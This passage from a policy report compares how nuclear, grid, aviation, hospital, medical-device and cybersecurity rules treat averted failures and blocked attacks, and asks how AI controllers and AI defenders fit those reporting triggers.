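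The NRC staff admitted that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. NRC normally posts a notice on its website by the next business day. Without the notice, the event would also be missing from the operations centre's database and from NRC's internal system for tracking operating experience. The staff expected routine inspections and the 60-day written reports to provide the missing information.

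The estimated savings were small. NRC put the net benefit over the life of the rule at about $3.7 million with a discount rate of 7%, and gave a 90% range of $1.6 million to $6.1 million. The undiscounted figures, in 2023 dollars, show who would gain:

| | One-off cost | Later saving or cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | −$332,000 | +$5,107,000 | +$4,775,000 |
| Nuclear industry | −$309,000 | +$3,995,000 | +$3,686,000 |
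| State and local governments | −$263,000 | −$65,000 | −$328,000 |

The industry would save a net total of about $39,000 for each of the roughly 94 US reactors over the life of the rule. The NRC would save more by handling fewer notices than the companies would by sending fewer. State and local governments would lose money, because some rely on the notices and would have to make other arrangements. The analysis doesn't include a dollar value for the harm of people learning about events later, so anyone who thinks prompt public notice is worth more than a few million dollars over the life of the rule could accept every figure and still reject the proposal.

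NRC had published the reasoning behind the draft in November 2022 and received 12 comment submissions, none of which changed its recommendations. The objections about lost visibility that NRC sets out in its 2024 paper came from inside the agency. One staff member formally refused to concur, arguing that the draft conflicted with NRC's principle of openness and that the work would shift to the resident inspectors, against the commissioners' instructions. The draft also did not fully account for new reactor designs. A separate dissent proposed keeping the notices about emergency cooling, valid activations and threatened safety functions, but giving plants more than eight hours to send them. It also proposed either keeping the notice about lost communications or consulting the states further about how its removal might affect their ability to protect the public.

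Neither side argued that a correct activation should go unreported. The petition concerned the immediate notices, and the 2024 draft relied on the written reports to keep NRC informed. When a safety system has worked and the plant is stable, NRC can rarely do much in the next eight hours that it could not do the following week, so the staff's case for ending the immediate notices is fairly strong. It is weaker for a condition that could have disabled a safety function, since other plants may have the same fault. The longer deadline in the dissent would have spared the companies the rush without making everyone else wait up to two months, and the staff paper doesn't make clear why that was not good enough.

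Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, required NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. According to NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the agency merged the reporting rule into a larger package. The rule had been due for publication in February 2028, but the package had a target of 23 November 2026, the order's deadline. Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026) reported in March that officials were on target for that date.

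The proposed package appeared in September, four months later than planned. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists its aims, which include updating the reporting of non-emergency events and reducing routine reporting and recordkeeping. The list does not identify which notices would be dropped. The public had 30 days to comment, half the period staff had planned in 2024. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that NRC had finalised under the order, so the reporting changes were still a proposal less than four weeks before the deadline.

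### Electricity, aviation, chemicals and British workplaces

Other industries require some reports when a safety system activates and others when an event has certain consequences. In electricity, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its standard EOP-004 covers reports of major disturbances, and PRC-004 covers equipment, such as relays, that disconnects lines. Companies also report emergencies to the US Energy Department on form OE-417.

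Aircraft collision-avoidance systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. US operators report some of these advisories under 49 CFR 830.5, and European operators do so under Regulation 376/2014. In the chemical industry, the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice RP 754 includes counts of how often safety systems are called on to act. British employers must report "dangerous occurrences" under the RIDDOR regulations, even if no one was hurt.

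| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Published? | Does a correct automatic action count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC EOP-004 | Listed disturbances, such as emergency disconnection of 100 MW of customer load | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | NERC and others named in the company's plan | Not routinely | Sometimes: automatic disconnection of customers does |
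| NERC PRC-004 | Protective equipment opens a circuit breaker | 120 days to decide whether it operated wrongly | Company's own records, for auditors; NERC collects quarterly figures separately | Overall rates | Only in the total number of operations |
| Form OE-417 | Listed emergencies, such as loss of 300 MW of load for over 15 minutes | 1 hour for the most urgent, longer for others | US Energy Department | Summaries | Only if it leads to a listed consequence |
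| 49 CFR 830.5 | Advisory that a crew on an instrument flight plan must follow to avert a substantial risk of collision | Immediately | National Transportation Safety Board | Not routinely | Yes |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Collision-avoidance advisory | 72 hours for the crew, then 72 for the company | National aviation authority | Aggregate data | Yes |
| API RP 754 | Activation of a safety shutdown or pressure-relief device | Set by the company | Plant management | No | Yes |
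| RIDDOR | Listed occurrences, mostly failures of equipment | Without delay, with a report within 10 days | Health and Safety Executive or another regulator | Statistics | Rarely |

The electricity rules cover averted blackouts the least. EOP-004 requires a report when three or more pieces of transmission equipment are unexpectedly lost in one disturbance, but only if the loss was "contrary to design", and it excludes equipment that successfully reconnected itself. Its drafters therefore deliberately left out a common type of successful automatic recovery. On the hot evening no customer lost power and no relay tripped, so the operator would not have to report under any of the three electricity rules.

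NERC's separate data collection on protective equipment is more promising. Companies report how many times the equipment operated and how many of those operations were wrong, because NERC needs the total to calculate an error rate. The grid industry therefore already counts correct automatic actions in bulk. It uses the counts to judge the relays, much as FRA uses its data to judge PTC, but the same total could also show that lines were tripping more often.

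The European and US aviation rules differ on whether someone must judge that an advisory was needed. Under the European list, a crew reports the advisory simply because the device issued it. Under the US rule, someone first has to decide whether the aircraft would have been at substantial risk of colliding if the crew had ignored the advisory. The European trigger is easier to apply consistently, but it also produces reports of advisories that prevented nothing. The US trigger is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but operators can interpret it in their own favour. Under both rules, the pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, so the reported events are near misses rather than silently averted failures.

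RIDDOR contains one trigger that resembles the nuclear rule. If a blowout preventer comes into operation at an oil or gas well because normal control procedures have failed, that is a dangerous occurrence. The activation is reportable even if the preventer worked perfectly, because it shows that the crew could not keep control of the well by ordinary means.

### When there is no moment of activation

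All the activation triggers above depend on a device that is idle most of the time. When a blowout preventer closes or a reactor trips, it is easy to see that it happened and roughly when. The controller on the hot evening moved three switches, so an inspector could find the moment in the log. AI that controls equipment continuously might not leave a distinct action in the log for an inspector to find.

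Suppose the operator installs a controller that manages batteries and power stations by sending them new settings every four seconds, which amounts to 21,600 corrections a day, or nearly two million a quarter. On a hot day, it starts relieving the weak line in the early afternoon, a fraction of a megawatt at a time. By evening it has prevented the overload, but no single correction did so. If every correction were reportable, there would be nearly two million reportable events a quarter, almost all meaningless. Requiring a report only after a recognisable activation would produce no reports at all, even though the controller had prevented an overload.

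The nuclear rule would not require reports of emergencies that an AI averted through a plant's ordinary controls. It applies to a list of protective systems, which omits the controls that adjust water flow and pressure all day. An AI in charge of those controls could keep the reactor further from its limits, so that the protection system tripped less often and the NRC received fewer notices. The plant might be safer, or the AI might be compensating for a deteriorating valve. Adding the AI to the list would still leave it unclear whether its actions had to be reported. An action based on a forecast doesn't fit easily with the idea of a valid signal, which responds to existing conditions. A company could also argue that everything a controller does in normal service is part of a planned sequence of reactor operation, which the rule exempts.

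Railroads would have a similar problem with software that eased off the throttle two miles before PTC needed to brake. The number of PTC enforcements would fall towards zero, even if drivers had stopped paying attention to signals. In theory, railroads could still keep the other rail count, by including cases where it was reasonable to assume that the software had prevented an accident. But with no brake application to mark those cases, they would have to find the relevant minutes in months of smooth driving.

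In aviation, an AI that adjusted flight paths ten minutes ahead would keep aircraft from getting close enough to set off an advisory, so neither the US nor the European trigger would apply. A chemical plant would count a demand only if the AI let the pressure rise enough to open the relief valve. Under the British rule for wells, the AI would count as the normal control procedure, so operators would have nothing to report as long as it worked. In electricity, EOP-004 and OE-417 would still require reports of blackouts and other listed disturbances. PRC-004 would apply when a relay tripped, but not when the AI changed a battery's output.

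In effect, these rules require operators to report disturbances that ordinary control could not handle. This is a sensible way to limit the number of reports, and it worked well enough when ordinary control was fairly weak and a separate safety system backed it up. A more capable controller handles larger disturbances, so operators report less often while coming to depend on the controller more.

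Lawmakers could instead define an event by how much of the controller's range is in use. For the weak line, an event might begin when the controller diverts more than half of its 60 megawatts and end once it has diverted less than a quarter for a full hour. Thousands of small corrections would then count as one event, and the gap between the two levels would keep one evening from producing dozens of events as the diverted load hovers around 30 megawatts. If the overload grew by three megawatts a month, as in the earlier example, the first report would come in the eleventh month, when the controller diverted 33 megawatts. The staff would not see an overload on their screens until the twenty-first month.

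This trigger works for one line with one known limit. If the operator buys a battery that raises the range to 120 megawatts, the overload isn't reportable until it reaches 60. That may be fair, since there is now more in reserve, but the line's condition goes unreported for another ten months. With several controllers, each could stay just under half its range while the network as a whole had little left. An AI that balances hundreds of devices may have no single range, because what it can still do for one line depends on what it is already doing for the others. The trigger would then depend on the operator's estimate of how heavily the line would have been loaded without the controller.

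The nuclear duty to report plant behaviour that nobody understands avoids some of this difficulty, because it depends on what the staff can explain rather than on whether a device activated. Under a similar duty, power network operators would have to report any correction their engineers could not explain. But the existing duty applies only during an event that already requires a notice. A version for continuous control would need someone to review the corrections regularly, or the strangest ones could go unnoticed.

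## Medicine: errors caught before they reach the patient

The rail and nuclear reporting duties mostly apply when a device acts. In a hospital, a report usually starts when a nurse, pharmacist or doctor notices an error. Staff can therefore report errors that no device detected, but an error that nobody notices goes unreported.

Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. The pharmacist may see the allergy in the record and cancel the order. If the pharmacist misses it, the patient may take the drug without reacting, or may have a severe reaction and need emergency treatment. Medical writers often use "near miss" only for the cancelled order, although the patient who took the drug and was fine also came close to harm. *Intercepted error* is a clearer name for a mistake that someone stops before it reaches the patient.

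### Pennsylvania's duty to report events without harm

Pennsylvania is the only US state that makes hospitals report safety events however minor, according to the Patient Safety Authority (2026), the independent state agency that collects the reports. The duty comes from the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* (2002). It would apply to the penicillin order as follows:

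| What happened | Term in the Act | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist cancels the order | Incident | Patient Safety Authority |
| Patient takes the drug and has no reaction | Incident | Patient Safety Authority |
| Patient has a severe reaction and needs treatment | Serious event | Authority and state Department of Health, within 24 hours of confirming it; patient, in writing, within seven days |

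Pennsylvania defines an *incident* as an event that could have injured the patient but neither caused an unanticipated injury nor required additional care. A *serious event* causes death, or an unanticipated injury that requires additional care. According to state guidance in the Pennsylvania Bulletin, the definition of a serious event doesn't depend on human error or preventability. A hospital therefore has to report one even if everybody did their job.

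The Department of Health regulates hospitals, while the Patient Safety Authority learns from the reports and gives advice. Hospitals report incidents only to the Authority, so they can admit to an intercepted error without telling their regulator. A hospital that fails to report a serious event risks a fine of $1,000 a day, but that fine doesn't apply to unreported incidents. According to the Authority's *Reporting Requirements*, hospitals can also send incident reports automatically from their internal reporting systems, but not reports of serious events.

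Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, counted 326,672 reports in 2025, of which 96.0% were incidents and 4.0% were serious events. Incidents include errors that reached the patient but did no harm, so the share that somebody intercepted is below 96%. The Authority spent about $7.8 million that year, or $24 per report. That includes its work on infections in nursing homes but not the time hospital staff spend writing reports, which probably costs more.

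### What the harmless events revealed

One of these reports led to a proposed national standard. *Use of Color-Coded Patient Wristbands Creates Unnecessary Risk* (2005) describes how clinicians nearly failed to resuscitate a patient because a nurse had mistakenly given the patient a yellow wristband. Yellow meant "do not resuscitate" in that hospital, but in a nearby hospital where the nurse also worked, it meant that staff should not use that arm. The Authority published a warning, and a task force drew up standard colours. In *Letters to the Editor*, the Authority's editors told Sacks (2006), who wanted a national standard, that the whole effort began with a single near-miss report. By September 2008 the American Hospital Association was urging hospitals nationwide to adopt three standard colours, according to *Wristband standardization* (2008). Neither hospital would have found the problem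 by checking its own colours, because each scheme made sense on its own.

Reports of harmless events also let researchers work out how often a type of event causes harm. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, the Authority's research director describes a study of patients who fell around the time they left hospital. These falls were more than two and a half times as likely to cause serious injury as falls at other times. From reports of serious injuries alone, the researchers could not have told whether falls around discharge were more dangerous or just more common.

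Jones said that few reports so far involve AI, and that those that do more often describe the AI catching a problem than causing one. In several, a radiologist overlooked a fracture and the AI found it. These cases were reportable because a person had made a mistake first. If the AI read the scan first and the radiologist agreed with it, there would be no mistake to report, even if the radiologist would have missed the fracture without the AI.

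It is harder to show that all this reporting has made patients safer. Magee, Marella and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Improving Patient Safety in Pennsylvania*, estimated that improvements in the state had saved more than 2,600 lives and $147 million by 2015. For each of five kinds of harm, they fitted a straight line to the yearly counts, used its starting point as the number expected without improvement, and counted the shortfall in later years as harm avoided. The method assumes that hospitals reported equally diligently throughout, and the researchers acknowledge that federal payment rules and other programmes were also pushing hospitals to improve. More than three quarters of the 21,300 avoided events were infections from catheters and central lines, which are counted only once a patient is infected. The estimate is therefore weak evidence for the value of reporting harmless events.

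The record on surgery at the wrong site is mixed too. WESA, a public radio station in Pittsburgh, reported that the rate fell by 40% after the Authority started a prevention programme in 2007, and that reports later fell from 19 a quarter to 12. But Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, summarises a study by Yonash and Taylor that found 368 cases from 2015 to 2019, or about 18 a quarter, which is almost the old level. Either the improvement faded or hospitals began to recognise and report more cases, and it isn't possible to tell which from the counts alone.

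### Voluntary reporting elsewhere

In most of the United States, hospitals can choose whether to report intercepted errors to anyone outside. Under the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, they can send reports to a *patient safety organization*, a federally listed body that analyses them. The Act generally keeps these reports out of court, but the patient's ordinary medical record can still be used as evidence. Pennsylvania's law also makes reports confidential, though *Eroding Privileges* (Gajer and MacDonald, 2023) describes a case in which a state court read the protection narrowly. The main difference is that Pennsylvania's hospitals have to report. The Authority now plans to set up its own patient safety organization, so the state may end up with both systems.

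England's experience suggests that a system can collect many reports without a legal duty to report. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) gives 804,069 incidents for the first three months of this year. Per person, that is roughly twice Pennsylvania's rate, partly because the English system also covers ambulances, mental health and community care. Hospital trusts have to connect to the system, but they mostly decide what to record, except for deaths and severe harm. Of the incidents with a harm grade, 64% caused no physical harm and another 30% caused low harm. Together these are close to Pennsylvania's 96%, which also includes minor injuries that needed only first aid.

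Acute hospital trusts in England record between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. NHS England warns against treating a low rate as a sign of safety, since it may mean that staff are not recording events. The share of incidents recorded as harmless also depends on the software, and it fell from 70.6% to 64.3% when England replaced its old system. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) suggests that staff may have given harmless events lower priority. But the new calculation also leaves out about 18,000 incidents a month, most of which probably involved no patient. If staff would have graded those as harmless in the old system, including them raises the new share to about 67% and removes about two fifths of the apparent fall.

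### Should the patient be told?

In Pennsylvania, the patient who had the severe reaction gets a letter from the hospital, but the Act doesn't require the hospital to tell the patient who took the penicillin without reacting or the one whose order the pharmacist cancelled.

One argument for telling patients is respect. The error concerned their own bodies, and they can't judge their care properly if they wrongly believe it went smoothly. Chamberlain and colleagues argued in a surgical journal in 2012 that doctors have a duty to disclose errors even when these cause no harm. Another argument is trust. A patient who learns of the mistake later, from a record or an overheard conversation, may wonder what else the staff kept quiet. The most practical argument is that the danger may not be over. If the allergy is missing from one of the hospital's records, another doctor could prescribe penicillin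 tomorrow, and a patient who knows it is missing can speak up.

On the other hand, the news may frighten patients who can do nothing with it. Pharmacists check orders because doctors sometimes get them wrong, so a cancelled order is also a sign that the hospital's defences work. Hospitals would also have to send a lot of letters, since Pennsylvania's hospitals file 32 reports per 1,000 patient days, or about one for every six five-day stays. Staff might also report fewer intercepted errors if each report led to an awkward conversation with the patient.

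Studies of patients support disclosure more clearly for errors that reached them than for intercepted ones. Witman, Park and Hardin (1996) presented 149 patients at a university clinic with hypothetical mistakes, and 98% wanted the doctor to acknowledge even a minor one. Gallagher and colleagues (2003) asked about near misses in discussion groups with 52 patients and 46 doctors. Some patients thought that hearing about near misses would teach them what to watch for, while others expected to find it upsetting. The doctors generally opposed telling patients about near misses. These discussions help explain people's reasons, but the groups were too small to show how common each view is.

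British rules leave most of these cases to the clinician. England's legal duty of candour, which took effect for NHS bodies in 2014, applies when an incident has caused, or could still cause, death or at least moderate harm, so in practice it doesn't cover the cancelled order. Guidance from the UK's regulators of doctors and nurses does cover near misses. It tells clinicians to use their judgement about whether to inform the patient, because silence can damage trust, but some patients may not need to know and could find the news distressing or confusing.

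Under the Canadian Disclosure Guidelines of 2011, hospitals should generally disclose an error that reached the patient, even if it did no harm, but generally need not disclose one that somebody intercepted unless the patient still faces a similar danger. This seems the best of the three rules, since it requires disclosure of an intercepted error when the patient can make most use of the information, and spares hospitals from sending hundreds of thousands of letters about dangers that have passed.

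### Defibrillators that act without the patient noticing

The pharmacist knows about the cancelled order, but a patient with an implanted defibrillator can survive a dangerous heart rhythm without anybody knowing at the time. The device measures the interval between heartbeats and intervenes when the heart has been beating too fast for a set time. For many fast rhythms, it first sends a short burst of weak pulses, slightly faster than the heart's own rhythm, which can break the electrical loop that keeps the rhythm going. Patients often don't feel this *antitachycardia pacing*. If it fails, the device delivers a shock, which a conscious patient will notice. In a trial by Wathen and colleagues (2004), pacing ended 229 of 284 episodes of one fast rhythm that doctors had traditionally treated with shocks.

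Such a rescue leaves a far better record than anything in the penicillin case. The defibrillator stores the time, the heart rate, the treatment, the result and a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Many devices send this data through a bedside unit or a phone to the manufacturer's server, where the patient's clinic can read it. A specialist can then check whether the rhythm was dangerous and change the patient's drugs or the device's settings. Bedside monitors rely on staff to respond to alarms, but the defibrillator treats the patient itself, so the review can wait until morning.

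Patients usually learn less. Clinics tell them to call after a shock, but a patient may hear about painless pacing only at the next appointment, if the clinic mentions it. Some patients have pressed for direct access to the data, and in 2015 the US government granted a copyright exemption that lets patients read what their own implants transmit. British driving rules also depend on what the patient felt. Car drivers must stop driving for six months after a shock or after pacing that came with symptoms, but not after pacing without them. That is reasonable for a rule about losing control of a car, but unnoticed pacing can matter a great deal for treatment because it may be the first sign that the heart is getting worse.

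Regulators do not routinely hear of cases in which a medical device saved a patient. In the United States, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody. It doesn't have to report a near miss in which the device worked and prevented the harm.

As with the power controller, the number of rescues depends on the settings. In the MADIT-RIT trial, Moss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different settings. With conventional settings, the device treated rhythms from 170 beats a minute after a few seconds, while with a higher limit it treated none below 200. Over an average of 1.4 years, the device correctly treated a dangerous rhythm in 22% of patients with conventional settings and 9% of those with the higher limit. The two groups had similar hearts, so many of the extra "rescues" must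 have been of rhythms that would have ended by themselves. Fewer patients died with the higher limit (3.2% against 6.6%), so judging the devices by their number of rescues would have favored the worse setting.

### From one patient to a city

The Canadian exception for continuing danger fits the averted blackout well. The line is still too small, and the next hot evening will strain it again. Most residents can do little about that, but a hospital can test its generators, and someone who depends on a ventilator at home can charge a spare battery. Once the operator has strengthened the line, the hospital and the ventilator user no longer need the warning, and the remaining reasons for telling anyone are respect and trust.

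Hospitals have had to decide whether to notify large groups of patients, for example after discovering that they used poorly cleaned instruments on thousands of people. Dudzinski and colleagues (2010) argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals should normally tell everyone affected, even if the chance of harm is extremely low. But those patients may already have an infection that a test could find. Residents whose lights stayed on have nothing to test for, so the argument supports warning them about a weak power line more than telling them about one evening when an outage was averted.

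The case against telling patients also changes when it is applied to power networks. Distress matters less, because a yearly count of averted blackouts doesn't single anyone out. But there is more reason for secrecy, because a doctor can tell one patient in private, while an operator that tells a whole city also tells anyone who wants to attack the network. Pennsylvania removes patients' names from its reports, which protects the patients while keeping most of what is useful to other hospitals. Removing a power line's name would protect the network much less in a city supplied by only two lines.

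Patients can sometimes choose another hospital, but residents usually can't choose another power network, so an individual resident has less use for the information. Collectively, though, residents pay for the network and can press for a larger line. They also have no one to read the controller's log on their behalf, as the staff of a defibrillator clinic do for patients, because the people who read it work for the operator.

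Pennsylvania's law offers a partial remedy by requiring every hospital to have a patient safety committee that includes two local residents who don't work for the hospital. The committee meets at least monthly, reviews the hospital's investigations of incidents as well as serious events, and recommends changes. A power company could give residents similar seats and show them its records of averted blackouts in confidence, without making its weak points public. They would need an independent engineer's help, since few residents could tell from a switching log whether the city had been in danger.

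## Cybersecurity: attacks that were blocked

Most averted failures in computer security, unlike an overloaded power line, involve an attacker who can try again the next day or use the same trick on a different operator. This makes news of a blocked attack unusually useful to other operators, but also unusually risky to publish. Most blocked attacks are trivial, such as the phishing emails and password guesses that filters and firewalls stop all day, and no authority wants a report of each one. Lawmakers have therefore had to decide which blocked attacks matter enough to report, and they have set different thresholds.

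### Europe: compulsory for incidents, voluntary for near misses

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers operators in energy, transport, health, water and many other sectors. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but that was "successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". An incident is an event that did compromise them, whether or not it caused harm. An intruder who reads one file on a control-room computer has caused an incident, even if the operator removes the intruder before anything breaks.

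Operators must report an incident if it is *significant*, meaning that it has caused, or "is capable of causing", severe disruption or financial loss for the operator, or considerable damage to others. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. For operators in the directive's upper tier, the maximum fine for breaking these rules must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

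Operators may report near misses voluntarily, with no deadline and no fine for staying silent, but the authorities may deal with compulsory reports first. Every three months, each country sends ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a summary with anonymised totals that include reported near misses. Europe therefore already has a system that could produce an aggregate report on blocked attacks. However, the article that requires these summaries doesn't require anyone to publish the totals, and a count of voluntary reports would partly reflect how willing operators are to report.

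For cloud companies and some other digital providers, a 2024 EU regulation counts smaller incidents with the same apparent cause as one significant incident if they happen at least twice in six months and their combined cost is high enough, usually €500,000. This is a sensible way to catch a recurring weakness, but because the threshold is financial, it would miss forty intrusions through the same hole if software stopped each one before it cost anything.

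One duty in NIS2 applies before an attack has succeeded. If a *significant cyber threat* may affect an operator's customers, the operator must tell them what they can do about it. A blocked attack can be the first sign of such a threat. As with Canadian hospitals, people hear about the danger while they can still act on it.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law for makers of software and connected devices, has required similar reports since 11 September 2026. Reporting near misses is also voluntary under this law, but manufacturers must report any flaw in their product that attackers are actively exploiting. The same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply, and a final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. This duty applies regardless of how much damage the attackers did, so a manufacturer may have to report an attack that its customer didn't have to report.

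### Britain: "likely to have" and "could have had"

Under Britain's current rules, an operator has to report an attack only once it has significantly disrupted a service. In a committee debate on 10 February, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that a hostile actor could therefore break into a network and wait there, ready to disrupt the supply of drinking water later, without anyone having to report it.

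The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would widen the definition of an incident from events that harm a network's operation or security to include those only "capable of having" such an effect. Operators would have to report incidents that have, or are likely to have, a significant impact in the UK, with an initial report within 24 hours and a full one within 72. The trade association techUK objected that "technically any phishing email is 'capable of' having a significant impact" if the recipient's defences are poor. Narayan assured the committee that failed phishing emails would not be reportable, because a significant impact would be unlikely. The government also plans to consult on technical thresholds and introduce the duties in phases, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026).

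Thresholds may deal with phishing emails, but techUK's objection applies to any test of what an attack could have done, because the result depends on which defences one assumes were missing. Almost every malicious email would be dangerous if there were no defences, while no blocked attack would count as dangerous if all of them were assumed to be in place.

For most sectors, the bill's test concerns future impact. Once an operator has removed an intruder for good, further impact is unlikely, so the operator probably has nothing to report. For data centres, the version that reached the House of Lords also covers an incident that "could have had" a significant impact, which includes an attack that is over and did no harm. Narayan told the committee that this wider duty was meant to capture near misses, and that it applied only to data centres because so much of the economy depends on them.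 The same reasoning seems to apply to a power network.

Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting "could have had" and narrowing the general definition to events that are likely to have an adverse effect, according to UK Parliament amendment papers. The wording is not yet final. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December.

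MPs also discussed whether to single out AI. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records the committee's debate on 5 February about Iqbal Mohamed's amendment on new kinds of failure in machine-learning systems, which expressly included failures whose impact somebody had "mitigated or prevented". Narayan replied that the bill was technology-agnostic and named no other source of risk, and the committee let the amendment drop. In October the government proposed its own amendment on AI security incidents, leaving the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Mohamed's wording would have helped with cases where somebody prevented harm from a failing AI, but it would not have covered emergencies averted by an AI that worked perfectly.

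### The United States: one rule under review and one in force

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It will require operators to report a *substantial* cyber incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. None of this applies until CISA issues a final rule. The agency published a draft in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

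In the 2024 draft, an incident is substantial if it does one of these things:

- causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the operator's systems
- seriously affects the safety or resilience of its operations
- disrupts its business or services
- gives someone unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, cloud company or other outside IT provider.

Blocked attempts fall outside this definition. CISA's examples of events that normally wouldn't qualify include some in which defences worked. In one, antivirus software quarantines a malicious program before it can run. In another, an attacker exploits a known flaw that the operator hasn't been able to patch, but the operator is watching for this and removes the attacker before much else happens. The fourth item in the definition is stricter, since access alone is enough. That makes sense, because a break-in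 at a supplier may expose all its other customers.

Industry still finds the draft too broad. One security executive quoted in Poireault (2026), *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, said it would cover about 316,000 organisations. They would have to keep logs and other evidence for two years after a reported incident. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, lists complaints about who has to report, what triggers a report, how fast it is due and how much it duplicates other reporting. CISA had not released its revised text when Wiley wrote in October, so companies could not tell how far the revision met these objections.

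A US rule already requires power grid operators to report failed attacks. CIP-008, a cybersecurity standard from NERC, gives operators one hour to report a compromise of an important control system once they determine that it happened, and until the end of the next day to report an attempted compromise. In 2018, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to add attempts to the standard because the commission thought the old version understated the threat. NERC had recorded no reportable cyber incidents in 2016, although a federal response team had handled 59 cyber incidents in the energy sector that year.

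Under CIP-008, each operator writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. An operator whose firewall rejects thousands of probes a day can exclude them, which keeps the number of reports manageable. But two operators that block the same attack may differ on whether to report it, and an operator that wants to avoid reporting can write narrow criteria.

### One attack, several reports

These duties overlap, so a single incident at a US utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of a reportable incident (AMPYX CYBER, *CIRCIA Harmonization*). If hackers entered a power company's control system and cut off customers' electricity, the company could have to file one report within an hour under CIP-008, another to the Energy Department on form OE-417, and, once CIRCIA takes effect, a third to CISA within 72 hours. If the company is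 publicly traded and decides the incident is important to investors, it also has to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of that decision.

British companies have the same complaint. Opposition members wanted the government to propose a single reporting channel within a year, but the committee rejected this by nine votes to six, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 7*. Narayan sympathised with the aim but thought a year was too short. Allison Gardner, an MP who had worked on a service linking the regulators of AI in the NHS, said they were still fixing its glitches after three years.

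Governments are trying to reduce the overlap between reporting requirements. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). In the EU, a sector's own law replaces the duties in NIS2 if its requirements are equivalent, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several laws.

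Duplicate reporting is a weaker objection to reporting averted attacks than to reporting live ones. During an attack, every form takes time from the people trying to stop it. After a blocked attack, an operator could usually send one report a few weeks later, and the agency that receives it could pass it on. The agencies' different definitions would remain a problem, because nobody can add up counts of different things.

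### When a report helps the next attacker

A report of a blocked attack may describe a weakness that has not yet been fixed. If a water company stops an intruder but needs six months to replace the faulty equipment, anyone who reads its report in the meantime learns where to attack. Even a count can reveal too much, because a report of thirty blocked attacks on one brand of remote-access device would draw attention to that device.

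A security researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and publishes when a fix is ready or after an agreed period, often 90 days. The Cyber Resilience Act allows a similar delay in exceptional cases. A manufacturer reports to a national response team, which normally shares the report with its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but in those cases may hold it back for as long as security strictly requires.

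NIS2 relies more on limiting who gets the information. Authorities must keep reports confidential, but after consulting the operator they can inform the public if that would help prevent or handle a significant incident or is otherwise in the public interest. Operators can share details of near misses with one another in closed groups. In the United States, CIRCIA will shield reports from freedom-of-information requests, as Poireault explains. The British government plans to share information internationally only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

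Restricted sharing has its own risks, because the authority's files become a target. In 2023, dozens of security experts objected to the 24-hour reporting duty in the draft Cyber Resilience Act, partly because it would give governments a running list of unpatched flaws. Their concern was reasonable, as a breach in January 2024 showed. Hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but it had to warn the companies that it was possible.

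Closed groups also leave out operators that haven't joined, which may run the same equipment with fewer people to protect it. Delay doesn't fully solve the problem either, because once a manufacturer releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Operators may need months to install the fix because they have to shut down a plant first.

The blocked attacker, however, already knows about the weakness. Keeping the attack secret hides the weakness from other attackers, but also from other operators, who may be attacked next. This is a good reason to tell other operators quickly and privately, and the public later, depending on how long the repair takes. A company can often patch software within weeks, but the city with two main lines may have to wait years for a bigger line. If publication had to wait for the repair, residents would not learn of the danger until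 it was over.

### An AI defender that needs eight seconds

Suppose an intruder uses a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software to log in to the computer that sends orders to a regional power network's switches. An AI defender detects the strange login, disconnects the intruder, cancels the account and changes a setting to close the flaw. All this takes eight seconds, no switch moves, and nobody hears about the attack that night.

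| Rule | Does anyone have to report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Arguable | It is an incident, but it may not be significant |
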